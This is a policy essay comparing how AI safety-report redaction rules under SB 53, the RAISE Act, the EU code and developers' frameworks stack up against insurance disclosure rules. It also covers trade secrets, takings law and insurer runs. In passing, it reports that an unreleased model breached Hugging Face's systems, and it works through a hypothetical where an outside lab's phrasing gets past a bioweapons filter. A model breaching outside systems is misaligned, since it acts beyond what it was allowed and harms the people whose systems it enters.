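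In return, Anthropic makes commitments that the EU code doesn't require. It aims to minimise redactions, will note each one in the public version, and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general. It also promises an external review if redactions keep outside researchers from judging the risk of models that could automate AI research.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, give final approval to each report. Anthropic can also change the grounds for withholding information. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, each of which needed board approval. It must publish any new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed, so readers could at least see if it added a ground.

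California's closed list may not apply to Anthropic's risk reports. The list covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53, and Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy. If the state's list does not apply, Anthropic's own list governs what it may redact from the reports, and the state's ban on misleading statements is the main outside limit.

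In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each category of dangerous capability it tracks, and its reasoning behind each major release. For its most capable models, it also promises information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise the results and safeguard information "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" allow other reasons, as Anthropic's terms do, but OpenAI does not promise there to disclose each redaction. Because OpenAI can summarise instead of redacting, readers may see no sign that anything was left out.

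These terms may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another appeared to approach a critical level of hacking ability.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the framework that SB 53 requires, so California's redaction clause applies to it. When OpenAI (2026) announced this document in May, it described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. System cards can fall under both frameworks. If OpenAI uses a system card as its transparency report under SB 53, it must describe and justify any redaction of the required parts, whatever its own framework allows.

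Google DeepMind has a similar policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.0 is dated 22 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The state's list applies to any document that Google publishes to comply with SB 53, as it does to OpenAI's.

### One test result under each set of rules

Suppose a developer has an outside laboratory test the filter that should stop its new model from helping with biological weapons. The laboratory agrees on condition that the developer never names it. It finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filter in three attempts out of 100. The developer's internal report contains the 3% figure, the phrasing, the laboratory's name and the method used to train the filter.

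In California, the developer could write a short summary stating that the filter failed in a small share of attempts. The law requires it to report how far outside evaluators took part, but not who they were, so it can omit the name without citing a ground. It can omit the phrasing and the training method too. It would need the redaction clause only if it started from the fuller document and blacked out parts of it. A developer that writes its public report from scratch may therefore have no redactions to explain.

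If the developer has signed the EU code, the AI Office receives the figure, random samples from the test, and a description of the safeguards that includes the training method. The developer must also provide the relevant exchanges if the successful phrasing is important for understanding the risk. The public gets a high-level description, and the developer doesn't have to mention what it removed.

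Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, the developer would probably redact the phrasing for public safety, the name because of the contract, and the training method as intellectual property. Readers would know about each redaction and possibly the reason for it. They would learn more about what was missing than they would under the EU code or from a summary under SB 53. OpenAI's framework would allow the developer to make the same redactions without noting them.

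The 3% figure is the hardest to classify. It seems to be exactly what the public needs to know, and it gives no instructions for causing harm. But the developer could argue that publishing it would encourage attackers to keep trying, since at that rate 23 independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Whether that makes redaction "necessary" to protect public safety is debatable. Under all of these rules, the developer would decide this for itself before publishing, and the public might never learn that the issue had come up.

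### Asking first or deciding alone

An insurer needs its supervisor's agreement to withhold a required figure, so it has to gather evidence and make its case in advance. A developer can keep one private unless somebody later forces its release. The developer may have to write a line of explanation, and the Attorney General then has to decide, without seeing the omitted passage, whether the omission was justified.

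There are practical reasons to let developers redact their reports without asking permission first. An insurer reports once a year, on a date known in advance, but SB 53's transparency report is due by the day a model is released, so requiring permission would delay either the release or the report. An authority that reviewed redactions would also have to hold and understand dangerous technical details, and each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. This second reason is weaker in the EU, where the AI Office already receives the full reports. Reviewing redactions after publication would avoid the delay.

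Insurance law requires an insurer to publish its capital figures without exception, but no AI rule described here does the same for a test result. The EU code comes closest because it requires the public summary to include a high-level description of the results, but a developer can remove information from that summary too. Under SB 53, a developer could redact even the conclusion of its risk assessment if it could show that this was necessary on one of the listed grounds.

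These rules also don't require a developer to restore a redacted passage once the danger or commercial value that justified the redaction has gone, whereas an insurer's permission to withhold information ends when the reason for it does. Under the state laws, the developer may destroy the unredacted text after five years, which would make it impossible to restore.

None of these texts lists fear of alarming the public as a ground for withholding information. They also don't list the worry that disclosure would speed up rival developers, which was Anthropic's reason for cutting evidence from METR's November assessment. In a document under SB 53, a developer with that worry would have to present it as a matter of trade secrets, public safety or national security. Anthropic's policy is open-ended enough to cover the worry without recasting it in those terms.

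The table compares the grounds, starting with the rule for insurers.

| Rule | Commercial grounds | Safety and security grounds | Other grounds | Duty to mark the gap | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II, Article 53 | Significant undue advantage for competitors | None | Secrecy owed to policyholders or other counterparties | Yes, with reasons | The supervisor, before publication |
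| SB 53 (California) | The developer's trade secrets | The developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security | Federal or state law | Yes, with reasons as far as the ground allows | The developer |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | The developer's trade secrets | The developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security | Federal or state law | Yes, with reasons as far as the ground allows | The developer |
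| EU code, full report to the AI Office | None | National security laws that apply to the developer | Existing confidentiality obligations, for outside evaluators' reports only | None stated | The developer, within those laws and obligations |
| EU code, public summary | Sensitive commercial information | Keeping safety and security measures effective | None | None stated | The developer |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Intellectual property and other confidential business information | Public safety | Legal duties, including contracts; personal privacy; list open | Yes, with a brief reason where possible | Anthropic |
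| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Intellectual property | Safety | None named; list open | None stated | OpenAI |

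## When is harm to the company's business a good enough reason?

A frank risk report can cost a company money in two ways. Rivals may copy something the company paid to develop, or customers may leave because they learn something bad about the company. Article 53 of Solvency II lets an insurer ask to withhold a pricing method that would give competitors a significant undue advantage, but it doesn't let the insurer withhold news of a capital shortfall because customers would leave. The rules for AI developers rely mostly on trade secret protection, which is much broader and can cover facts that readers need.

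### How a cost of disclosure hides bad results

Suppose each company knows the quality of its own product. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across companies, and customers value a company at the quality they expect from it. If publishing quality costs nothing and nobody can lie about it, companies don't stay silent. While every company is silent, customers value each one at the average, 0.5, so any company above 0.5 gains by publishing. The companies still silent then average only 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing. Customers come to treat silence as a sign of low quality, and companies disclose without a law requiring it.

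Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed how a cost of disclosure stops this process partway. If publishing costs a company c, because rivals learn something useful, a company that publishes is worth x − c. If every company below some level t stays silent, customers value a silent company at the average of that group, t/2. A company exactly at t does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2 and t = 2c.

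If publishing reduces a company's value by c = 0.1, every company with a quality below 0.2 stays silent. A company with a quality of 0.19 would be worth 0.09 if it published, but it is worth 0.10 if it stays silent. Customers also value a company with a quality of 0.02 at 0.10, because they can't tell the silent companies apart. If c is 0.5 or more, no company publishes.

In this example, publishing would harm every company's business equally, yet only the companies with the worst results withhold them. An exemption meant to protect know-how can therefore hide mostly bad results.

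A company can also withhold bad results when customers wrongly believe that disclosure would cost it something. If customers believe disclosure costs every company 0.3, they expect every company below 0.6 to stay silent, and they value a silent company at 0.3. A company with no secrets to lose can then hide any result below 0.3, which it would have had to publish if customers had known that disclosure cost it nothing. AI developers with no secrets to protect therefore benefit from a general belief that AI developers have valuable ones.

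The model assumes that the people who read the report can penalize a company for withholding information. An insurer's customers can, because the reported risk affects them. The people whom a dangerous AI model might harm are often not its customers, and a business that uses the model to answer emails may not care how it performed on a bioweapons test. The developer may therefore lose little business by withholding the result, so even a small commercial harm from disclosure could be enough to prevent it.

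### What counts as a trade secret

US federal law defines a trade secret as information that has independent economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. California's definition is similar (PPC Land, 2026), and the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive has the same elements.

Information must have more than trivial value to qualify as a trade secret, but the value need not be large. An insurer that wants to withhold information has to show that disclosure would give competitors a significant and undue advantage. The word "undue" gives the supervisor some room to consider whether the public has a fair claim to the information. A court applying the trade secret definitions has no such room, because they concern the secret's value to its owner and not its value to anyone else.

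Hattingh (2025), a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, writes in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that almost anything inside an AI company could qualify as a trade secret. Examples include model architecture, training data, computing power, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work.

The amount of computing power used to train a model is plausibly a trade secret if the developer has kept it secret and rivals could use it to estimate the cost of catching up. Withholding it would be harder to justify under the insurance test. A rival that learned the figure would know roughly how much to spend, but not how to get the same result for the money. The figure also matters to the public, because it determines whether California's SB 53 covers a model.

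The case for secrecy is stronger for test methods. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient safety test that any competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise, so the developer has to redact the whole procedure. A supervisor applying the insurance test might well find that disclosure would give competitors a significant advantage. It is less clear whether that advantage would be undue, because a rival may use a copied safety test to find dangers in its own models, which is good for the public, whereas it would use an insurer's pricing method to take customers.

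The fact that a model has a certain capability can also be a trade secret, in Hattingh's view, if the developer treats it as one and revealing it would weaken the company's competitive position. Suppose an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks. Rivals would learn that this is achievable, and might put more money into it. But a risk report that leaves out the capability has failed at its main job. The advantage to rivals would hardly be undue, and a rule like the one for insurers' capital figures would put the finding beyond the reach of any commercial ground. (Whether such news makes the whole industry move faster is a separate argument.)

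Knowledge of what does not work can also be a trade secret. If a developer spends six months on a safeguard that fails, a rival that hears about it can save those six months. But readers deciding whether to trust the developer's safeguards would want to know about the failure.

### The developers' case

Disclosure can harm a developer's business. The law firm Goodwin (2026) summarises the position of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that developers invest heavily in finding good training data because its quality and uniqueness are central to a model's performance. A rival that learned where to find this data could skip much of the search.

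Trade secrecy is also often the only legal protection developers have, for reasons Musser (2026) gives in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical training process produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Patents require an invention specific enough to define and don't cover abstract ideas such as a new algorithm. Much of AI's progress comes instead from better data selection, heavy spending on computing, good management and accumulated know-how. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers give the same explanation for why AI companies now so often sue competitors and former employees over secrets.

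A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public, unlike a patented invention, so a regulator that orders too much disclosure can't undo the mistake.

Companies can also copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. This can reproduce much of the stronger model's behaviour for far less than the original cost. Musser argues that developers whose products are already so exposed have good reason to control what else they reveal. If rivals could copy every improvement immediately, a developer would have less reason to pay for the next one. This includes safety research, where a company might hesitate to spend millions on a better test if its competitors would get it for nothing.

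This incentive argument is a good reason to protect methods but a much weaker reason to protect results, because a developer doesn't need exclusive use of the finding that its own model is dangerous. A developer might look less hard for dangers if it had to publish whatever it found, but lawmakers can deal with that by requiring it to run the tests.

Harm to a company is not always harm to competition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, lists competition, accountability and public trust among the things that greater transparency can advance. When a rival learns something useful, customers may get a better or cheaper product. Society loses only if developers then invest less, so a developer that wants secrecy to protect its business should be able to say which investment it would not have made without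 that secrecy.

### What companies said when researchers asked

Researchers have asked AI companies for information that the companies don't usually publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, ranging from the size of the training data to protection for whistleblowers, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though the researchers had changed most of the items and some of the companies.

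Anthropic said of 27 items that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". That may be true of all 27, but Anthropic didn't explain in that answer what a competitor could do with any of the information. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information for 33 items, and Google did the same for 30. For some items, Google gave specific reasons, not all of them commercial. For environmental effects, it cited the lack of a standard method of measurement.

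Google's reason for withholding the amount of computing power is the most detailed. It argued that the figure, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data, could help competitors work out its approach. That is a reasonable worry about publishing all of those details together, but Google got no points for describing the model's basic properties or architecture, so competitors would have lacked most of the other details. Google could reply that information leaks and that it can't predict which detail will be the last one competitors need, but that reasoning would let a company withhold almost any number forever.

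Google also described the total cost of developing its model as highly confidential business information. IBM published the cost of developing Granite 3 8B, about $10 million. Of this, $4 million went on data processing, and $2 million each on searching for the best training settings, the final pre-training run, and later training and experiments. A rival reading this learns how much IBM spent on the search but not which settings worked best, so it would still have to do its own search.

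IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues reasonably conclude that companies' own choices explain much of the difference, but IBM isn't a close comparison for Anthropic or Google. Its model was small and the weights were already free to download, so competitors had less to gain from learning how it was made. IBM's example shows that a company can publish all this and stay in business, but not how much the same disclosure would harm a frontier developer's business.

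The pattern of disclosure fits Verrecchia's model fairly well. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, which help sell the models. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that also serve consumers directly, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions and take on some of the risk themselves. One company refused to take part, saying this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms focused on business customers, although the three highest scorers were all such firms.

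Wan and colleagues also suggest motives for withholding information that have little to do with rivals. Describing training data is risky because copyright owners are suing several developers, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing a model's risks could also encourage customers harmed by the model to sue. These lawsuits are a real threat to a company's business, but disclosure would add to that threat by helping people enforce their rights. The law doesn't accept fear of litigation as a reason for withholding information, so a company that cites competition when it fears litigation is substituting a reason that the law does accept.

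### A public-interest limit

In September 2025, Hattingh wrote about bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois that all let developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets, even if the redactions made a safety document incomprehensible. One danger was that a valid trade secret might also be key to understanding a model's risks. Another was that developers would have other reasons for redacting information that was only doubtfully a trade secret, and the definition is so broad that they could nearly always argue it applied.

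Hattingh proposes barring developers from redacting information as a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact it on another ground, such as public safety. The law could add specific rules where the answer is clear, such as always exempting model weights from disclosure, or always requiring enough detail about a safety test for readers to judge whether it was adequate.

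Some laws already limit trade secret protection for health and safety information. California's Public Resources Code excludes certain health and safety data from that protection, and Pennsylvania's storage tank rules can require companies to disclose information that bears on public health even if it is a trade secret.

Hattingh would also let the state contest redactions. The developer would send its redactions and its justification for them to the attorney general for review. If the attorney general objected, the developer could respond and suggest another way of conveying the same information, and would then publish a revised document. US rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge trade secret claims, and members of the public can petition for a challenge.

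The public-interest limit would change the outcome in several of the earlier examples. A developer could not hide a dangerous capability or a failed safeguard just because rivals would like to know about it. It could probably still withhold the inner workings of an efficient test if it published enough for readers to judge the result. The limit would depend heavily on the power to contest the developer's decisions, because the developer would first decide what the public needs, and it has an interest in deciding that the public needs little. The redaction clauses that California and New York later enacted contain no such limit.

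### When disclosure counts as taking property

In the United States, forcing companies to disclose trade secrets raises a constitutional problem. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides in order to register them. The law guaranteed secrecy for data submitted between 1972 and 1978. The Court held that Monsanto had a reasonable expectation, backed by its investment, that the agency would honor that guarantee, so breaking it could be a taking. Monsanto had no such expectation for data submitted after the law changed in 1978, because it knew that disclosure was possible. The Court left the law standing because Monsanto could seek payment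 for whatever the government had taken, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of the law.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients to the state, which was allowed to publish them if doing so could reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court invalidated the law even though nobody had promised the companies secrecy. Hattingh attributes this to a long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. Musser notes that the two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was invalid. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys its whole value and is therefore automatically a taking. The other applied a more flexible test that considers how much value the owner loses, whether the owner had reasonable expectations, and how closely the law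 resembles an ordinary seizure of property.

Hattingh fears that today's AI laws will create the same kind of expectation. If developers spend years redacting trade secrets without challenge, they could later argue, as the tobacco companies did, that they invested because they expected those secrets to stay protected. This concern is serious for information that already exists but weaker for future models, because under *Monsanto* a state can announce a stricter rule and apply it to what companies develop or submit afterwards. But *Philip Morris* shows that a judge may infer an expectation from custom alone, so lawmakers have some reason to set the limit early.

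A redaction clause also helps protect the state against legal claims. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes SB 53's clause as a safety valve, because a company that may redact its trade secrets would have little basis for claiming that the law takes them. Adding Hattingh's limit would reduce that protection.

Musser suggests three ways to reduce the risk. A law could state from the start that the government may publish what it receives, although some scholars argue that a state can't make companies surrender a property right in exchange for a licence. It could also set up arbitration to compensate companies for lost secrets, as the pesticide law did. A court would then be less likely to strike down the whole law. Lawmakers could instead set performance standards for models and let companies keep their methods private.

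### xAI's suit over training data

The first large test of the takings argument in AI concerns training data, not risk reports. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources, its size and whether it includes copyrighted material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law takes the value of datasets without compensation. It said datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also made free speech and vagueness claims. In a later motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it said the law "hands competitors a roadmap".

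On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret but found xAI's argument too abstract, according to PPC Land. xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it had not alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Courts in that part of the country require a company to identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field.

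OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which didn't help xAI. Sokhansanj calls these summaries high-level and general, and argues that if California accepts them, xAI would have to show why the same level of detail would hurt it more than its competitors. In xAI's favour, the law covers models released since January 2022, including those released before California passed it, so xAI can say that it built some of its datasets without expecting to disclose anything.

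xAI appealed. It now argues that competitors could learn which data to gather for themselves from an incomplete list of its sources, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. The case in the lower court is on hold, and the law remains in force.

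The speech claim may matter more than the takings claim for AI risk reports. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, because all three compel companies to publish information. A ruling on trade secrets alone would probably threaten them less. Opponents of the suit whom Transformer interviewed think the company will probably lose.

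Whatever the appeals court decides, Judge Bernal's approach would be a useful test when a developer withholds information from a risk report for commercial reasons. The developer would have to identify the secret, at least to whoever checks the claim, and explain how it differs from what competitors already know. Anthropic's standard sentence in the Transparency Index would fail that test, but the details of an original and expensive test method could pass.

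### Secrecy owed to contract partners

Disclosure may also harm a developer's business if it breaks a confidentiality agreement. The developer's contracts to license data from publishers, rent computing power or hire outside experts to test its models may each contain a confidentiality clause. If the developer breaks one, the other party can sue or refuse to work with it again.

SB 53's trade secret ground for redaction covers only a developer's own secrets, not those of other companies. Martinez, in an article for the American University Business Law Review, points out that a developer may therefore breach a confidentiality agreement by redacting too little or face a state penalty by redacting too much. These agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but they may not allow disclosures that it only permits. Martinez recommends that new contracts explicitly allow both kinds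 of safety disclosure, and possibly require the developer to warn the other party before publication.

Wan and colleagues' Transparency Index generally awards the point when a contract forbids disclosure, as long as the company is clear about the obligation. Readers then know why the information is missing. But a company could earn the point by agreeing to secrecy that it wanted anyway.

In its former Guideline 32, EIOPA told insurers not to promise secrecy about anything that their public reports had to contain. A similar rule for AI developers would suit data suppliers quite well. A newspaper that licenses its archive may not want other developers to know what it charged, since that would weaken its position in the next negotiation. But a developer rarely needs to include the price in a risk report. It may need to disclose that the training data included, for example, a large collection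 of virology papers, and it could do so without naming the supplier or the fee. Very few suppliers would refuse a contract that allowed this.

Evaluators are a harder case, partly because keeping their methods secret can be useful. If an evaluator's test questions became public, developers could train their models on the answers, and the test would no longer be valid. A government laboratory might also use classified methods and refuse to work with a developer that couldn't promise to protect them. A complete ban on secrecy could therefore leave developers with fewer evaluators and less reliable tests.

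In insurance, the worry was about confidentiality promises that the insurer made to a reinsurer or another partner, but in AI the developer often makes the evaluator promise confidentiality. Martinez cites OpenAI's network of outside testers, whose members are likely to have to sign confidentiality agreements. A rule copied from Guideline 32 would not cover these agreements, because it applies only to what the company itself has promised. The developer can release an evaluator from such a promise at any time, so the promise gives the developer no reason to withhold anything.

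A rule for evaluators would work better if it protected their methods but not their conclusions. The contract could keep the test questions, the classified techniques and even the laboratory's name secret. Neither side could use the contract to hide how the model performed or that the evaluator disagreed with the developer's risk assessment. If publishing a result would reveal the method, the developer could instead report how serious the evaluator judged the result to be. The rule would also have to cover voluntary reports, because policies such as Anthropic's accept contracts as a reason for redaction.

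## Could a frank report start a run, and does AI have an equivalent?

Bad news in an insurer's public report could, in principle, start a run. Policyholders would rush to cash in their policies, the insurer would have to sell assets at a loss to pay them, and those who stayed would bear that loss. Article 53 of Solvency II doesn't allow insurers to withhold information for this reason. The best-known runs on life insurers were triggered by a rating cut, a market crash or the supervisor's intervention, not by a risk report. AI developers have an even weaker case for withholding information on these grounds, because customers who leave a developer don't make its models more dangerous for those who stay.

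### How policyholders can run

Most kinds of insurance give customers no reason to run, because someone who cancels a fire policy, for example, gets back at most the unused part of the premium. But many life policies are also savings products, which the policyholder can surrender (cash in early) for an amount set by the contract. The insurer has put the money into bonds and loans that pay out over many years, and it may get a poor price if it sells them in a hurry.

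Suppose 100 policyholders can each take out 1 today. The insurer's assets will be worth 110 if it holds them but would fetch only 80 if it sold them all now. The insurer is sound, and if nobody leaves, each policyholder eventually gets 1.10, assuming the insurer passes on everything it earns.

If 20 policyholders leave, the insurer has to sell a quarter of its assets to pay them. The rest will be worth 82.5, or about 1.03 for each of the 80 who stayed. If 40 leave, it has to sell half, and the other 60 get about 0.92 each. In general, when n policyholders leave, each of the others gets

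110 × (1 − n/80) / (100 − n).

This drops below 1 once about 27 have left. After 80 have left, nothing remains for the last 20.

A policyholder who expects only a few others to leave should therefore stay, but one who expects 30 to leave should try to leave before them, even though the insurer was sound to begin with. In 1983, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig described the same problem for banks. A report could set off such a run without containing any new information about the assets, if each reader thinks it will alarm the others.

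If the insurer is unsound, policyholders have a reason to leave whatever the others do. Suppose the assets will be worth only 90 if held. Those who stay then get 0.90 each even if nobody leaves. Keeping this secret doesn't remove the loss, but it affects who bears it. If ten well-informed policyholders quietly take out 1 each, the other 90 are left with 0.875 each.

The risk of a run also depends heavily on what the contract pays people who leave early. In the original example, if they got only 0.90, leaving would become the better choice only after about 59 others had left. If they got 0.80, which is what the assets would fetch, those who stayed would receive 1.10 however many left, and nobody would have a reason to run. The trade association of American life insurers (ACLI, 2026) lists surrender charges, tax costs and regulators' powers to intervene among the reasons why runs on insurers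 are less likely than runs on banks. The association has an interest in saying so, but it is right that surrender charges make runs less likely.

### What set off the real runs

General American Life, an insurer in St. Louis, had borrowed $6.8 billion from large investors through contracts called funding agreements. Many of them could demand their money back at seven days' notice, but General American had invested it for much longer. In July 1999 it took back about half of these agreements from ARM Financial Group, a partner that had been carrying the risk. CNNfn's *MetLife buys GenAmerica* (1999) reports that several rating agencies then downgraded General American and investors rushed to redeem. The company couldn't pay them all at once, so it placed itself under state supervision. Within about two weeks, MetLife had agreed to buy its parent for $1.2 billion.

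A downgrade by Moody's started this run, and General American had tried to control what the rating agencies heard. The trade newsletter Insurance Observer found that General American's agreement with ARM barred ARM from mentioning the deal to any rating agency without General American's approval. Some analysts and journalists thought Moody's should have given the company time to sort out its problems before downgrading it. The newsletter called this ridiculous, because an agency's job is to give an honest opinion whatever the consequences.

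The critics had a point, though. Insurance Observer estimated General American's loss on the funding agreements at $400 million to $600 million, against a surplus of $1.3 billion at the end of the previous year. If that estimate was right, the company may still have been solvent when the run began. But investors who renewed their agreements during a delay would have been lending to a company that Moody's already knew was weaker than its rating indicated.

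Some contracts include "downgrade puts", which let the customer demand repayment if the insurer's rating falls. At a Society of Actuaries (2000) session, a speaker recalled that in early 1999 American insurance regulators had discussed these clauses in investment contracts sold to municipalities. With such a clause, a published opinion about the insurer can lead to a demand for cash even if the customer isn't worried.

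In the summer of 2007, institutional investors withdrew $18 billion from American life insurers. It is hard to tell how much of such a run comes from fear that others will withdraw first, because the insurers' real prospects usually get worse at the same time. In *Self-fulfilling Runs*, Foley-Fisher, Narajabad and Verani (2015) separated the two causes using the contracts, which let holders ask for their money back on set dates. The amount that others could withdraw first therefore varied for reasons unconnected with the insurer's health. They concluded that self-fulfilling expectations caused 40% of the run, or about $7 billion. In the version published in 2020, Foley-Fisher and colleagues put the share at 40% or more.

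This is good evidence that people can run on an insurer partly because they expect others to. But these investors were professionals who watched the market and each other, and households with life policies may react much more slowly. American insurers also had no equivalent of the SFCR, so no such report could have prompted either group to run.

Ethias was the third-largest insurer in Belgium. Its "First" account was legally an insurance policy, but customers could withdraw money at any time without an exit fee, although some owed tax on withdrawals. In autumn 2008, customers could see that Ethias was losing money on the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers and on a large stake in the bank Dexia, whose share price was collapsing. According to the European Commission's *State aid NN 57/2008* (2009), they were withdrawing €10 million to €40 million a day by mid-October. Withdrawals peaked at more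 than €50 million on 20 October, the day the Belgian authorities announced a €1.5 billion rescue.

Customers withdrew between €400 million and €800 million from the account that month. The Commission gives only ranges because it removed the exact amounts from the public version of its decision as confidential. Even the higher figure is less than 3% of Ethias' balance sheet, which EUbusiness puts at €28.6 billion. At the end of September, before the withdrawals sped up, Ethias already had less than half the capital it needed, so customers had good reason to worry about what they had learned from the financial news.

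When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds held by Eurovita, an Italian life insurer, lost value, and its customers could earn more by surrendering (cashing in) their policies and investing elsewhere. By the end of September 2022 it no longer met its Solvency Capital Requirement, according to the IMF's *Technical Note on Selected Issues in Insurance Supervision and Regulation* (2026). The Italian supervisor, IVASS, rejected Eurovita's recovery plan as unrealistic in January 2023 and appointed an administrator on 31 January. Surrender requests then surged, and IVASS froze surrenders from 6 February until the end of October. *Italy Prosecutors Probe False Accounting Allegations Related to Insurer Eurovita* (Parodi and Za, 2023) also reports that news of the appointment hastened the surrenders.

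Unlike the other companies, Eurovita had to publish an SFCR. But its report for 2022 wasn't due until April 2023, two months after the freeze began, so it can't have started the run. A more accurate report a year earlier might even have helped. Eurovita had reported a solvency ratio (its capital as a percentage of the requirement) of 136% for the end of 2021, which an inspection cut to 116%. Publishing the lower figure would have warned customers while Eurovita was still above the legal minimum of 100% and had more time to find new capital.

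Eurovita also shows how a delay can be unfair. Four months passed between the shortfall and the administrator's appointment, and Solvency II lets an insurer with a realistic plan stay silent for up to six. Customers who cashed in during those four months got their money, while those who waited could not get theirs for almost nine months. Holders of large policies may be more likely to leave early. Across Italian life insurers in 2023, policies worth more than €500,000 made up 1% of surrendered contracts but 29% of the money paid out, and the IMF notes that holders of such policies respond more to returns elsewhere.

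These cases suggest that people usually run on insurers that are already in serious trouble. They don't prove that a report could never start a run, and a company that expected one might have kept its report vague. *Bank Failures* (2026) similarly concludes that bank runs were common before deposit insurance, but that the banks that failed in them were mostly insolvent already. One reason is that many depositors pay little attention, so they don't react to what they think other depositors will do. Policyholders, who may look at a policy once a year, are probably even less attentive.

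### Stopping a run without secrecy

Supervisors can stop a run by suspending the right to withdraw. The Bank for International Settlements' *Insurer resolution framework* includes this among the powers that authorities need when an insurer fails, for a limited period while they prepare a solution. Unlike secrecy, which benefits those who hear the news first, a freeze treats all remaining policyholders alike. But people can't reach their savings during a freeze, and customers of other insurers may start to fear the same treatment.

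A regulator may also be unable to block withdrawals in time. South Carolina's insurance commissioner began proceedings to take over Atlantic Coast Life in September 2026 and later asked a court to stop policyholders from cashing in their policies. Insurance Journal's *SC Judge Blocks Commissioner's Moratorium on Atlantic Coast Life Policy Surrenders* (2026) reports that the judge found the court had no authority to do this at that stage. This may be especially bad for the insurer, because policyholders now know that the commissioner wanted to stop them from leaving and that they can still leave.

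Other remedies reduce the reason to run. Belgium extended its deposit protection scheme to policies like the First account in November 2008, and Ethias replaced the account with one that charged 1.5% for withdrawals in the first three years. After Eurovita, the head of IVASS called for a review of the rules on guaranteed policies that customers can cash in at preset values, and for Italy to consider a guarantee fund (Signorini (2023), in *Intervento del Presidente dell'IVASS*). Italy has since set one up for life insurance. In the example with 100 policyholders, a credible guarantee of 1 for everyone who stays would remove the reason to run, so the insurer could publish any information without starting a run.

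### When disclosure destroys risk-sharing

Economists have a more general argument for keeping some information private. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that true information can leave people worse off if it arrives before they have insured each other. Suppose one of ten insurers is about to lose 50, nobody knows which, and each can survive a loss of 10. If they agree to share the loss, each pays 5 and all ten survive. If a report identifies the losing insurer before they agree, the other nine have no reason to share the loss, and that insurer fails.

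Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner applied this idea to bank stress tests in *Stress tests and information disclosure* (2018), and found that risk-sharing can require some disclosure. Suppose now that four of the ten insurers will lose 50 each. Sharing the losses equally would cost each insurer 20 and make them all fail, so they don't share, and four fail. Full disclosure doesn't help, because the six healthy insurers won't pay for the others. But if the supervisor names three of the four, the remaining seven can share the one remaining loss at a cost of about 7 each, and only the three named insurers fail.

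This argument gives a supervisor a reason to think carefully about how much detail to publish on the whole industry, but it gives an individual insurer much less reason to redact its own report. Hirshleifer's insurers are all equally ignorant when they agree to share risks, whereas a real insurer usually knows more about its own condition than its partners do. If it hides a loss to get cheap reinsurance, it is passing on a loss it already knows about rather than sharing a risk.

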